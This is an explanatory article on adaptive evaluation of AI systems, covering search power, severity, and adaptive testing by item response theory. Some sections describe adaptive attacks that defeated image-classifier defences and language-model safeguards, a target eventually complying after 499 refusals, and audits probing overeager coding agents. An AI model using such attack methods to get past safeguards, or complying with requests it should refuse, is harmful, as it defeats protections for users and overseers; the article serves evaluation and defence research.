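# Adaptive evaluation of AI systems: tests that change in response to observed behaviour

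## What makes an evaluation adaptive

An evaluation of an AI system is a procedure for giving it inputs and recording what it does. AI companies, independent testers and government institutes run evaluations to find out what a system can do and how it misbehaves, and companies use the results when deciding whether to release a model. In the simplest kind, someone writes the questions in advance and every system answers the same ones. In an adaptive evaluation, what the system does early in the test affects what comes later. *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments* (Chernoff, 1973) compares this way of working to that of a physician who diagnoses an illness through a series of tests.

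The *target* is the system under test. The *evaluator* is the person or program that chooses the tests, and the *judge* is the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a failure. One person can do both jobs, but automated evaluations often split them. In Petri, an open-source toolbox from the AI company Anthropic, an "auditor" model acts as the evaluator and simulates situations for the target, and a separate model scores the transcripts. Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 and has used it on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *test budget* is the number of attempts, or the time and computation, that the evaluator may use. It is often small. When experts have to check each answer by hand, practitioners commonly make do with 10 to 50 cases, according to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026).

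Stated exactly, an evaluation is adaptive when at least one later choice depends on the target's earlier responses. Write *x*₁ for the first test and *y*₁ for the target's response to it, and so on. After *t* − 1 tests the evaluator holds a record of every test and response so far, and the next test is some function π of that record:

*x*ₜ = π(*x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Zhou and colleagues define an auditing strategy the same way, except that their function picks a group of inputs and the auditor then draws a test at random from that group. Nobody has to write the function down, so a human tester who follows hunches also has a strategy in this sense, though an unknown one. In a fixed evaluation, the function doesn't depend on the target's responses, because the evaluator sets all the tests, and their number, before the target responds to anything.

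An evaluation is adaptive if a different answer from the target on an early test could have changed any later test, the stopping point, the hypothesis or the scoring method. Otherwise, it is fixed.

The idea is older than AI. Until the middle of the twentieth century, statistical theory dealt almost entirely with experiments whose size and composition were fixed in advance. *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (Robbins, 1952) described an emerging alternative in which the size and composition are "functions of the observations themselves".

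### What can adapt

The most familiar kind of adaptive evaluation uses earlier results to choose the next test item. Zhou and colleagues audited a language-model pipeline that reads clinical notes and extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, in 28 categories. The pipeline's accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. Their automated auditor had no access to the category labels. After each new human-checked result, it retrained a predictor of the pipeline's performance and used the predictions to choose what to sample next. It came to sample the low-accuracy categories far more heavily than the others (the rank correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84).

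An evaluation can also adapt its difficulty. Chernoff describes the up-and-down method for finding the dose of a substance that produces a response with a given probability. The experimenter lowers the dose one step after a response and raises it one step after no response. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a more elaborate method of this kind for language models. The evaluator starts with a few items spread across the difficulty range, estimates the model's ability, picks the most informative item at that estimate, and updates the estimate.

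In a conversation or a simulated workplace, the scenario adapts, because there may be no list of items to choose from. Petri's auditor acts, observes the target and acts again. The moves Anthropic lists include sending a message, making up the result of a tool the target has called, and rolling the conversation back. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a later adaptation of Petri that takes transcripts of coding agents at work, cuts each one at some point, and has an auditor steer what follows. This evaluation is adaptive even though only the steering adapts. The investigators specify beforehand which behaviour the auditor should try to observe and what the judge should look for, and the judge sees only the target's side of the conversation, not the auditor's reasoning.

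An evaluation can adapt the number of tests while keeping everything else fixed. Robbins traces this to factory inspection. Under Dodge and Romig's double-sampling scheme, an inspector draws a first sample from a lot and counts the defective pieces. He accepts the lot if there are few enough, rejects it if there are too many, and otherwise draws a second sample and decides on the total. Similarly, an AI evaluator might work through a fixed list in a fixed order but stop once the answer looks clear. The choice of items and the choice of when to stop can be adapted separately. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on more efficient benchmarking, classifies 36 methods as adaptive. Of these, 21 mainly choose what to test next and 15 mainly decide when to stop or what verdict to return.

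The hypothesis can also adapt, though people notice this less. An auditor of a system that answers science questions might begin by suspecting chemistry, find that the failures cluster in the postgraduate questions, and go on to test the narrower claim that the system is weak at advanced chemistry. The auditor has then used the data both to form the claim and to test it. The framework of Zhou and colleagues lets the auditor change the hypothesis at every step by "betting" against a different suspected weak group.

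Finally, the scoring rule can adapt. Ling and colleagues describe schemes that leave easy cases to a cheap automated judge and escalate uncertain ones, so the target's response affects who marks it. A team that rewrites its definition of failure after reading the first transcripts is also adapting its scoring, though teams usually don't describe it that way.

### Evaluations that change without adapting

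A benchmark whose maintainers replace the questions every quarter is not adaptive, because every model tested that quarter gets the same questions regardless of its answers. Ling and colleagues likewise count a "living" benchmark as adaptive only when results from the system being tested guide later tests or the decision to stop.

Randomness doesn't make a test adaptive. An evaluator who draws 200 questions by lottery from a bank of 10,000 has a fixed evaluation, because the answers don't affect which questions are drawn. Robbins illustrates the difference with two coins of unknown bias and a prize of one dollar for every head. One rule is to pick a coin at random and stick with it, so that no result affects which coin is tossed next. Another is to keep the same coin after heads and switch after tails, which is adaptive but involves no random choice after the first toss. A player using the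 random rule can win as much as 50 cents less per toss, on average, than someone who knows which coin is better. Under the switching rule, the worst long-run average shortfall is about 17 cents.

Hostile prompts don't make an evaluation adaptive either. A set of trick prompts that someone wrote last month is a fixed evaluation, however nasty the prompts. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company builds fixed sets of tasks around failures it already knows about and tracks them from one model to the next, and it separately uses AI agents to elicit misbehaviour adversarially. Whether a set of questions is adaptive also depends on which model is being tested. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on testing AI systems, mentions DynaBench, a project in which people write items that fool current models. The process adapts to those models while people are writing,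 but if the items are stored and all given to next year's model, the test is fixed for that model.

Evaluations that begin with a short pilot are harder to classify. The evaluator gives the target a few probe questions, uses the answers to put together a tailored batch, and then runs the whole batch without further changes. Ling and colleagues classify such methods as fixed-subset compression because responses in the main batch don't change what follows. They add that fixing the batch does not make the two stages together statistically non-adaptive, or the ordinary average unbiased. Under the definition used here, the evaluation is adaptive because the batch depends on the target's earlier responses.

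### Measuring a level and finding failures

People adapt tests either to find defects or to measure reliability, and a method that suits one purpose can be useless for the other. Software engineers have argued over this distinction for decades. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) separated "debug testing", where the tester probes a program for defects in order to remove them, from "operational testing", where the tester runs it on the mix of inputs it will meet in use and waits for failures, which yields a figure for reliability. Debug testing may be better at finding defects if the tester's intuitions are sound, but it gives no defensible figure for the program's reliability afterwards, and some of the defects it finds may cause failures so rarely in use that fixing them hardly matters.

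NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) divides AI evaluations by subject into those that assess what systems are capable of and those that look for problematic behaviour. Evaluations of either kind can also differ in purpose. An evaluator can measure how truthful a model generally is, and can also search for weaknesses in its arithmetic.

When the aim is measurement, adapting the test saves effort. A question that is far too easy or too hard for a model reveals little about it, and *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) questions whether the same items could ever suit both a model early in training, close to guessing at random, and a highly capable one. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) therefore choose the questions that reveal most about each model's ability, a technique from educational testing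 called computerized adaptive testing. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted statistical models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and found that roughly ten adaptively chosen items were enough for several benchmarks, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%.

Any such measurement needs a stated *estimand*, the quantity that the reported number is meant to estimate. This is easy to get wrong even when the test doesn't adapt. If a target gives in to a certain kind of attack 1% of the time, a single attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, but the chance that at least one of 392 attempts succeeds is about 98%, as Stanford AIMS Lab works out, even though the target is no less safe.

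An evaluator looking for failures wants to know whether something is wrong and where. A *failure case* is a single input on which the target fails. A *failure mode* is a describable group of inputs on which the target performs below a stated threshold. Zhou and colleagues require the group to have an average score below a threshold *q* and to make up at least a share ε of the inputs (5% in their experiments). Without a minimum size, every single failure would count as a failure mode. Frankl and colleagues made a similar distinction between failure points and failure regions in ordinary software, though they defined a region as the set of failure points that one change to the program eliminates.

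An evaluator looking for failures tests the target where it looks weak, so the results don't show how it performs on average. Zhou and colleagues make this point about sampling that seeks out difficult cases, and they test only whether a failure mode exists.

### Twenty categories and forty tests

Suppose a target handles 20 kinds of task, all equally common in use. It fails 40% of the time on one kind and 2% of the time on each of the other 19, so its overall failure rate is (40 + 19 × 2) / 20 = 3.9%. The evaluator knows the 20 kinds but not their failure rates, and can make 40 test attempts.

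Under a fixed plan, the evaluator runs two tests in every category. The target passes each test in the weak category with probability 0.6, so it passes both, and the evaluator misses the weakness, 36% of the time. Under an adaptive plan, the evaluator runs one test in each category, then runs the other 20 in the category where a failure appeared, dividing them up if there was more than one. Detection then depends on a single test of the weak category, which the target passes 60% of the time, so the adaptive plan is clearly worse if the aim is only to detect the weakness.

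Part of the trouble is that in about 41% of runs the first round finds no failures, and the evaluator stops with half the budget unused. Using the rest for a second pass through all the categories would lower the chance of a miss to about 44%, which is still above the fixed plan's 36%. Robbins described the same dilemma in a two-stage experiment, where a small first stage is a poor guide to the second and a large one leaves too few observations to make use of what it has shown. He thought this dilemma was characteristic of all sequential design.

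The adaptive plan helps when the first round does catch a failure. In about 27% of runs, the weak category fails in round one and no other does. All 20 remaining tests then go to that category and about 8 of them fail, so the evaluator ends with about 9 failures in 40 tests, all in that category. A category with a true failure rate of 2% would almost never produce 8 failures in 20 tests. The fixed plan gives much weaker evidence. The weak category most often shows one failure in two tests, and in more than half of all runs at least one healthy category also shows a failure, so the evaluator has little basis for telling them apart.

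The 9 failures in 40 tests overstate the overall failure rate. They come to 22.5%, nearly six times the true 3.9%, because 21 of the 40 tests fell in a category that makes up one-twentieth of the target's work. An evaluator who kept track of how the tests were allocated can correct for this by weighting the results. Even within the weak category, the raw rate of 9 in 21 is slightly high because it includes the failure that drew the evaluator there. The 20 follow-up tests alone, with about 8 failures, give the correct rate of 40%.

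## When adapting a test strengthens the evidence and when it weakens it

The 40 tests of the previous example could also have turned up no failures. Suppose the evaluator thinks the target is equally likely to have the 40% weakness or to be sound, meaning that it fails 2% of the time in every category. If the fixed plan finds no failures, the probability of the weakness falls from 50% to 27%. If the evaluator uses the adaptive plan and stops after a first round with no failures, the probability falls only to 38%, because the adaptive plan is more likely to miss the weakness.

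### What a pass is worth

The argument for judging evaluations this way runs as follows:

1. A result supports a claim to the degree that the result would have been unlikely if the claim were false.
2. When a target passes an evaluation, the claim at issue is that it has no serious flaw of some stated kind and size.
3. A target that does have such a flaw will still pass whenever the evaluator fails to find it. The probability of finding it is the *search power*: the probability that the evaluator would find a failure mode of a given size if the target had one.
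4. So a pass supports the claim only as far as the search power is high.
5. Adapting the tests changes the search power. It goes up if the evaluator learns something useful from the early answers, and can go down if the early answers mislead.
6. Adapting also changes the chance of a false report, because an evaluator who decides what to look for after seeing the answers has more ways to be fooled.

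Adapting a test makes a pass stronger evidence when it makes the evaluator more likely to find a flaw that exists. In the same evaluation, adapting can also weaken the evidence for a reported pattern of failures, by making the evaluator more likely to report a pattern that doesn't exist.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a number on the value of a pass. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the target has a serious flaw, let *s* be the search power, and assume that a sound target always passes. Then

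P(flaw given a pass) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)]

If the odds that a system has a flaw are even beforehand, and it passes a test that catches the flaw 10% of the time, the probability that it has the flaw is still 0.45 / 0.95, or 47%, so the evaluator has learned almost nothing. If the test catches the flaw 90% of the time, the probability falls to 0.05 / 0.55, or 9%.

| Search power | Chance of a flaw after a pass, if 50% before | Chance of a flaw after a pass, if 10% before |
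|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% | 5% |
| 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.1% |

In the table, a sceptic who runs a strong test and an optimist who runs a weak one both reach 9%. But the optimist was nearly as confident before the test, so it would be misleading to cite the pass as the reason for that confidence.

A test's search power depends on the size of the flaw, because large flaws are easier to find than small ones. A fixed evaluation of 200 inputs drawn at random from real use will show at least one failure 87% of the time if the target fails on one input in 100, 18% of the time if it fails on one in 1,000, and 2% of the time if it fails on one in 10,000. A developer who reports "no failures in 200 tests" therefore has good evidence against a flaw that affects one input in 100, but practically none against a flaw that affects one in 10,000.

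This calculation is easy for random sampling, but nobody can do it for a human tester who follows hunches. Adapting a test may well increase its search power, but it also makes that power harder to determine. One way to estimate it is to plant a flaw and see how often the evaluator finds it. Zhou and colleagues did this with a set of difficult science questions. They simulated an AI system whose performance was degraded in chemistry, mainly at the higher levels of education, and ran each auditing method 100 times. Their adaptive auditors found the flaw substantially more often than auditors that followed a plan set in advance. The pre-specified audits frequently passed the flawed system, and Zhou and colleagues warn that people could misread such a pass as a sign of robustness. An auditor that knew in advance where the flaw lay could establish it in as few as 15 to 25 observations, so there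 was still considerable room for better search methods.

### Why a failure proves more than a pass

A correctly judged failure shows that the target can fail, whether the evaluator found the input at random or after three weeks of trying. The strength of the evidence from a pass, however, depends on how the evaluator searched. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe this asymmetry for defences of image classifiers. They state that one successful attack is enough to show that a defence can be bypassed, whereas its developer has to show that no attack can succeed.

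However, the failure proves only that the target can fail. A target that fails on one input in ten can produce the same failed transcript as one that fails on one in ten million. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs to know how many inputs it tried and how it chose them.

The proof also depends on the judge's accuracy. Suppose the judge wrongly marks one in every 1,000 harmless responses as a failure. Over 20 tests this hardly matters, but over 500 tests of a target that never fails, there is a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. An adaptive evaluator can increase that risk, because it steers towards whatever the judge marks as a failure, including the judge's mistakes. A second judge can catch these mistakes with little extra work, since it only has to check the few responses that the first one flagged.

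Zhou and colleagues handle the asymmetry by testing two claims at once. They assign the model the claim that it has no failure mode, and the auditor the claim that its strategy will eventually uncover one. Evidence against the auditor's claim shows only that the model has passed this particular audit, and an ineffective auditor will produce that evidence for almost any model.

Zhou and colleagues prove that passing the audit amounts to general robustness, provided that the auditor's strategy eventually tests groups below the threshold whenever a failure mode exists. Many strategies meet this condition, including sampling at random while gradually learning where the target does badly. But the proof concerns what happens as the budget grows without limit, so an evaluator with 40 tests may use an excellent strategy and still be far from the point where the guarantee applies. Zhou and colleagues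 also found in simulations that the better auditors needed substantially more observations before passing a sound system, which they regard as desirable.

### Severity

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, gives a more exact version of the principle that a result must have been unlikely if the claim were false. A hypothesis *H* passes a severe test with data *x* if:

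- *x* fits *H*, and
- the test would very probably have produced a worse fit, or none, if *H* were false.

Mayo (2024) traces the idea to Karl Popper, who held that observations support a theory only when they result from serious attempts to refute it. She derives from this the minimal rule that people have no evidence for a claim if they have done little or nothing that would have exposed any flaws in it.

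When a target passes, the test's severity is its search power. Severity describes the test and needs no prior odds, so Mayo does not calculate the probability that the target is flawed, as one would with Bayes' rule. With the prior of the optimist in the table, Bayes' rule gives a 9% chance that the target is flawed after it passes a weak test, and that is the right number to act on if the prior was reasonable. On Mayo's account, the optimist may well have other grounds for confidence, but the weak test has added almost nothing to them. Mayo's account is more useful when a company publishes an evaluation as evidence for people who don't share its prior.

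The phrase "if *H* were false" is hard to pin down. *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* points out that the denial of a precise hypothesis covers many alternatives. If someone at a tasting is not merely guessing, her true success rate could be anything except 50%, and the data will be much more probable under some of those rates than under others. Mayo answers that one has to specify a particular denial, for instance that a quantity differs from its supposed value by more than a given amount. Evaluators can likewise state how large a failure mode they are ruling out, because without a size, the claim that a model passed a severe test has no definite meaning.

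Adaptive scoring can also make a pass worthless by the standard of severity. Mayo describes a rule for reconciling a theory with conflicting data by adding whatever assumption restores the fit. The theory can never fail under this rule, so it has not been tested. A development team follows the same rule if it reads each failed transcript, finds a reason why the prompt was unrealistic or the judge too strict, and excludes the case from the count. Each reason may be sensible, but if the team would have found one for any failure, the procedure has zero search power, however hard the evaluator worked.

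### Use-novelty

A competing account, *use-novelty*, holds in its simple form that data used to build a hypothesis cannot also count as support for it. *Use-Novelty, Severity and a Systematic Neglect of Relevant Alternatives* credits this account to the philosophers Elie Zahar and John Worrall.

The rule is appealing for adaptive evaluation because an auditor can choose a hypothesis to fit the results already seen. An auditor who reads 40 transcripts and notices that three of the failures involve dates may conclude that the target is bad with dates, but would have concluded something else if the failures had been different. In the example with 20 categories, the rule would count only the follow-up tests as evidence about the weak category.

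Mayo agrees about cases like the auditor's and works through an example. Researchers compare breast-fed and bottle-fed children on 20 factors, find one difference that is significant at the 5% level, and report only that one. If none of the differences is real, the chance that at least one of the 20 will look significant is about 64%. The severity of the test is therefore about 0.36, instead of the 0.95 it would have been if the researchers had picked that factor in advance.

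But she rejects the general rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts one of her counterexamples. A teacher adds up a class's exam scores, divides by the number of students, and concludes that the result is the class average. The teacher built this hypothesis entirely from the data, yet the data support it extremely well, because the calculation would hardly ever give that figure if it weren't the average.

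Mayo thinks the rule seems plausible because people confuse how likely a procedure is to produce some hypothesis that fits with how likely it is to produce one that fits *and is false*. The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober had objected that, on her criterion, even measuring a desk with a tape would count as a poor test, since the tape always gives some length. Mayo replies that this is harmless as long as the tape seldom gives a wrong length. Searching through 20 factors is different because it often gives a wrong answer. By the same reasoning, the common complaint about adaptive testing, that a determined evaluator will always find something, is serious only if what the evaluator finds is often not there.

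Novelty also doesn't guarantee a good test. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, Mayo (1996) notes that novelty and severity can each occur without the other. For example, a developer who writes 30 easy questions before training a model and then reports a perfect score has met the requirement of use-novelty but learned very little about the model.

Worrall's later position is subtler than the simple rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a theory has a general core and free parameters, and data that fix a parameter support the resulting specific theory only if the core has independent support. In his example, a physicist calculates the wavelength of sodium light from the pattern of light and dark bands produced by a sodium lamp. The calculation assumes the wave theory, so the bands do not by themselves support that theory, but they do support the specific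 claim about the wavelength if other evidence supports the wave theory. Steele and Werndl (2018), in *Model-selection theory*, reach a similar view of the simple rule from work on climate models and call the intuitions behind it too crude.

### A failure after 500 attempts

Suppose an evaluator tries to get a target to do something it should refuse, and bases each new attempt on the earlier refusals. The target refuses 499 times, then complies on attempt 500, and the evaluator stops. People draw very different conclusions from this, and the two accounts have to deal with each conclusion separately.

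On Mayo's account, the claim that the target can fail has passed a very severe test, provided that the judge was right about the last response, because a target that could not fail would never have produced a genuine failure, however many times the evaluator tried. The 499 refusals weaken the claim only by giving the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nobody needs a second failure to know that the first one happened, so simple use-novelty is wrong to discount the response on the grounds that the evaluator built the claim "this input makes the target fail" from it. Worrall's later version correctly counts the response, because there are independent reasons to trust the judge and the log, and these serve as the well-supported core.

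*The target has a weakness to inputs of this kind.* Now the long search matters. A target with no particular weakness, which slips at random on 0.2% of attempts, will fail at least once in 500 attempts 63% of the time. This is almost the same figure as for the researchers with 20 factors. Attempt 500 may have worked because the evaluator had gradually learned what the target was susceptible to, or because it was the lucky ticket. Both accounts say that the evaluator cannot tell from this one success. Running similar inputs again would help, and needs little effort. If the target fails on two of 20 fresh attempts, random slips at 0.2% are no longer a plausible explanation, since they would produce that result less than once in 1,000 times. (Using fresh data for confirmation has complications of its own, which come up with false patterns.)

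The least secure conclusion, and one that developers like, is that the target is hard to break because it took 500 attempts. The number of attempts depends on the evaluator as well as the target, and someone more skilled might have needed only five. A severe test of the claim requires evaluators who would have succeeded quickly if the target were easy to break. Use-novelty doesn't help here, because it doesn't account for the evaluator's skill.

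Severity does better than the simple form of use-novelty on all three conclusions, but Iseda argues that severity alone can't separate good from bad reuse of data. He finds that ordinary confidence intervals, which Mayo accepts, are no more severe than a kind of after-the-fact tailoring of hypotheses that she rejects. He thinks the difference depends partly on whether the investigator has systematically neglected relevant alternatives. Evaluators can check for neglected alternatives without settling the philosophical dispute. For example, someone who interprets attempt 500 as a weakness to role-play should also have tried similar inputs without the role-play.

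People also disagree about whether stopping at the first success should itself change the strength of the evidence. That question belongs with the rules for ending a test, and it does not affect the basic claim that the target can fail.

### Safeguards that passed their own tests

The best evidence that weak tests overstate robustness comes from studies in which new evaluators retested systems that had already passed. The early studies concern image classifiers. In the 2010s, researchers found that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make a classifier label it wrongly. Many groups proposed defences, tested them, and reported good results.

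Athalye and colleagues tested nine such defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of all nine claimed, without a mathematical proof, that their defences held against an attacker with full access to the classifier. Athalye and colleagues attacked each defence under the conditions its developers had set, such as a limit on how much the attacker could change the picture. They defeated six completely and one partially.

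The usual search for a damaging alteration relies on a signal from the classifier about which small changes will increase its error. The seven defences had looked good because they spoiled that signal, some of them unintentionally. The search stalled, and the developers recorded a pass even though a better search could still find damaging alterations. The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from altered pictures, and their developers had made more modest claims. The stronger of the two got 47% of the altered pictures right.

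Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a good result comes from a weak search rather than a robust target. For example, an attacker who can alter the picture without limit should always fool the classifier, because they can replace the picture entirely. If the attack sometimes fails, it is faulty. Like planting a flaw, this lets the evaluator check the search on a case where the right answer is known.

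In the following years developers began to test their defences against adaptive attacks, which in this field are attacks designed for a particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose 13 recent defences from three leading conferences and defeated every one, reducing accuracy well below what the developers had reported. Most ended up no better than a baseline model. The developers of 12 defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the developers of the other did not reply.

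Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, so "13 out of 13" is not a failure rate for defences in general. They reported on every defence they initially selected, so they did not leave out any they failed to break. They also say that some of the underlying techniques may have merit.

For almost all of these 13 defences, the developers had already run an adaptive attack themselves, but they had often reused one that defeated an earlier defence without working out how to change it for the new one. The attacks that succeeded were consistently simpler than the ones that had failed, and used well-known tools. So adapting a test does not guarantee an effective search. Even the searches that stalled in 2018 were often literally adaptive, because they adjusted the picture step by step according to how the classifier responded. The comparisons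 in image classification are therefore between poor searches and good ones.

*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that the higher standard greatly reduced the number of weak defences that gained attention and showed how hard it is to produce a general defence. Adversarial training is among the few approaches that kept any advantage.

The comparison with fixed tests is more direct for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 safeguards adaptively and achieved attack success rates above 90% against most of them. For most of the safeguards, the developers had originally reported rates near zero.

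These gaps may not be due to adaptation alone. The second evaluators usually also had more skill, time or computation than the first, and the studies weren't designed to separate these advantages. Nicholas Carlini also co-wrote all three, so they show what unusually experienced people can find. This does little to restore confidence in the original passes, because a pass is supposed to hold against capable attackers too, and the original tests evidently had far less search power than the developers believed.

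### Is an unlimited attacker realistic?

A developer could reasonably object that these studies set an impossible standard. Someone will break almost any safeguard given enough attempts, plenty of computation and full knowledge of how it works. Ordinary users don't have these advantages, and a safeguard that stops nearly everyone is worth having. An evaluation that counts one success after an enormous search as a defeat may be measuring the attacker's resources.

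Athalye and colleagues accept part of this. They say that assumptions about an attacker should be realistic, that a developer may keep some aspects of a defence secret, and that developers should state the exact conditions under which their claims hold. But they reject artificial limits on computation. They argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is not more robust, in any useful sense, than one that takes one second.

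One of their cases shows how unreliable such limits can be. The developers of a defence that randomly resizes and pads pictures tested it against a restricted attack, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 32.8%. They dismissed a stronger attack as computationally "impossible", but Athalye and colleagues carried one out and reduced accuracy to zero.

Nasr and colleagues add that they want to learn whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. They don't deny that forcing an attacker to do a lot of computation can provide real security, as it does in cryptography. But breaking a good cipher takes more computation than any current technology can provide, whereas an attacker can buy a day on a cluster of graphics processors.

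The reply seems right when a developer claims that a safeguard will withstand determined attackers, as most of these developers did. It is weaker against a developer who claims only that ordinary users will seldom see a failure. The effort needed to find a failure matters to that claim, and the evidence for it has to come from tests that resemble ordinary use, with a stated limit on the number of attempts. Nasr and colleagues grant that filters can be useful against unsophisticated attackers. Relying on the effort of the search is still risky, because an input that worked on attempt 500 may also work for other people. Whoever found it can post it online, and the next person may then need only one attempt.

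## Adjusting difficulty to measure ability

Evaluators measuring a target's ability adapt the test to save effort, whereas attackers adapt to find an input that works. The usual method for measuring ability is computerized adaptive testing, which selects questions whose outcome is uncertain.

### Putting questions and models on one scale

The technique rests on item response theory, a family of statistical models that place test-takers and questions (*items*) on the same scale. The simplest is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. Each target has an ability θ and each item has a difficulty *b*. The probability that the target answers correctly is

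*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − *b*)))

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the target's ability and the item's difficulty. A target whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one three units more able succeeds 95% of the time. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. The zero point is arbitrary, and testers often put it at the average ability of the group they used to set up the scale.

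The model also gives the value of each answer. Write *y* = 1 for a correct answer and *y* = 0 for a wrong one. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to θ is then *y* − *P*, and the variance of that slope is the item's *information* about ability, which works out as *P*(1 − *P*). Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is

SE = 1 / √(sum of *P*(1 − *P*) over the items given)

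| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a correct answer | Information per item | Items needed for a standard error of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 45 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 57 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 106 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 246 |

An item matched to the target's ability therefore gives as much information as five or six items that are three units too easy or too hard. An item one unit off still gives almost 80% of the maximum, so adaptive testing saves a lot only if the ordinary test contains many items that are two or three units away from the target's ability.

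The two-parameter model also gives each item a *discrimination*, *a*, which measures how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. Information becomes *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), so at the same chance of success, *P*, an item with double the discrimination provides four times as much information. The three-parameter model also allows for weak test-takers sometimes guessing the right answer.

### How the test proceeds

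The psychometrician Frederic Lord worked out much of the theory from the 1950s onwards, but tests that adapt to each candidate became practical on a large scale only when computers could update their estimate of a candidate's ability between questions. Adaptive tests are now common in licensing examinations for nurses and doctors, according to *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

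The evaluator first builds a calibrated item bank by giving all the items to many test-takers and fitting the difficulties to the results. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used the published results of more than 3,000 language models for their system, ATLAS. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* used results from 102 models. Zheng and colleagues used answers from more than 40,000 Chinese medical students. The evaluator then treats the difficulties as known, leaving only the new target's ability to estimate.

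ATLAS starts with an ability estimate of 0 and gives the target the item whose difficulty is closest to 0. Suppose the target gets that item and one of difficulty 1 right, then misses one of difficulty 2. Under the Rasch model, the most likely ability is the one at which the expected number of correct answers on these three items equals the actual number, two. That ability is 1.80, with a standard error of 1.3. The most informative next item has a difficulty near 1.8. A correct answer to it raises the estimate to 2.45, and a wrong answer lowers it to 1.22. As answers accumulate, each new one changes the estimate less.

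This calculation fails when every answer so far is right, because the most likely ability is then infinite. ATLAS and the system of Zheng and colleagues avoid this by starting with a prior distribution over abilities, updating it with the answers, and using its mean as the estimate. On short tests, this pulls estimates for very strong or very weak targets towards the middle.

The test usually ends when the standard error falls below a threshold, so its length depends on the model being tested. Fluid Benchmarking tested the language model OLMo1-7B throughout its training and needed about 20 items at the beginning, but more than 80 midway, to reach the same precision.

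### Why different questions can give comparable scores

Two models that take the same adaptive test may see hardly any of the same questions. Their percentages of correct answers are useless for comparing them, because a test that works well pushes every model's percentage towards 50%. Their ability estimates can still be comparable.

Suppose model A gets 15 of 20 items right at difficulty 0, and model B gets 10 of 20 right at difficulty 2. The Rasch model estimates A's ability at 1.10 and B's at 2.00, so B ranks higher despite its lower percentage. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) calculate the confidence in such a ranking by dividing the difference between the two estimates by their combined standard error and looking up the result in the normal distribution. Here the probability that B is more able is 91%, below the 95% they require, so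 the evaluator would continue testing.

This works because, in the Rasch model, the odds of a correct answer are exp(θ − *b*). When two targets face the same item, the difficulty cancels and the ratio of their odds is exp(θ₁ − θ₂), so the comparison is the same whichever item is used. The abilities cancel in the same way when comparing two items, so results from suitable groups of test-takers should agree on which item is harder and by how much. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* uses the Rasch model for this property, which is weaker in the models with more parameters.

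Choosing items adaptively doesn't spoil the estimate either. The selection rule depends only on answers already recorded, so once those answers are known, the choice of item adds no information about the target's ability. The likelihood is therefore the same as if the items had been fixed in advance. An ability estimate also accounts for the difficulty of each item used, unlike the raw failure rate in the earlier example with 20 kinds of task.

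All of this holds only among items on a common scale. Li and colleagues calibrated their bank in separate blocks to save computation, and could put the blocks on one scale afterwards because every model had answered every item. Without such a link, an ability of 1.5 on a mathematics bank can't be compared with 1.5 on a medical bank. Zheng and colleagues warn that even two medical examinations would need a linking study before their scores could be compared.

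### How much of the saving comes from adapting

Li and colleagues calibrated ATLAS on 90% of their models and tested it on the other 10%. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of about 5,600 common-sense questions, ATLAS needed 41 items on average. Its ability estimates differed by an average of 0.157 from those based on the whole item bank, against 0.240 for 100 items drawn at random. On WinoGrande, another common-sense benchmark, it used 70 items and its average error was 0.155, against 0.167 for random selection.

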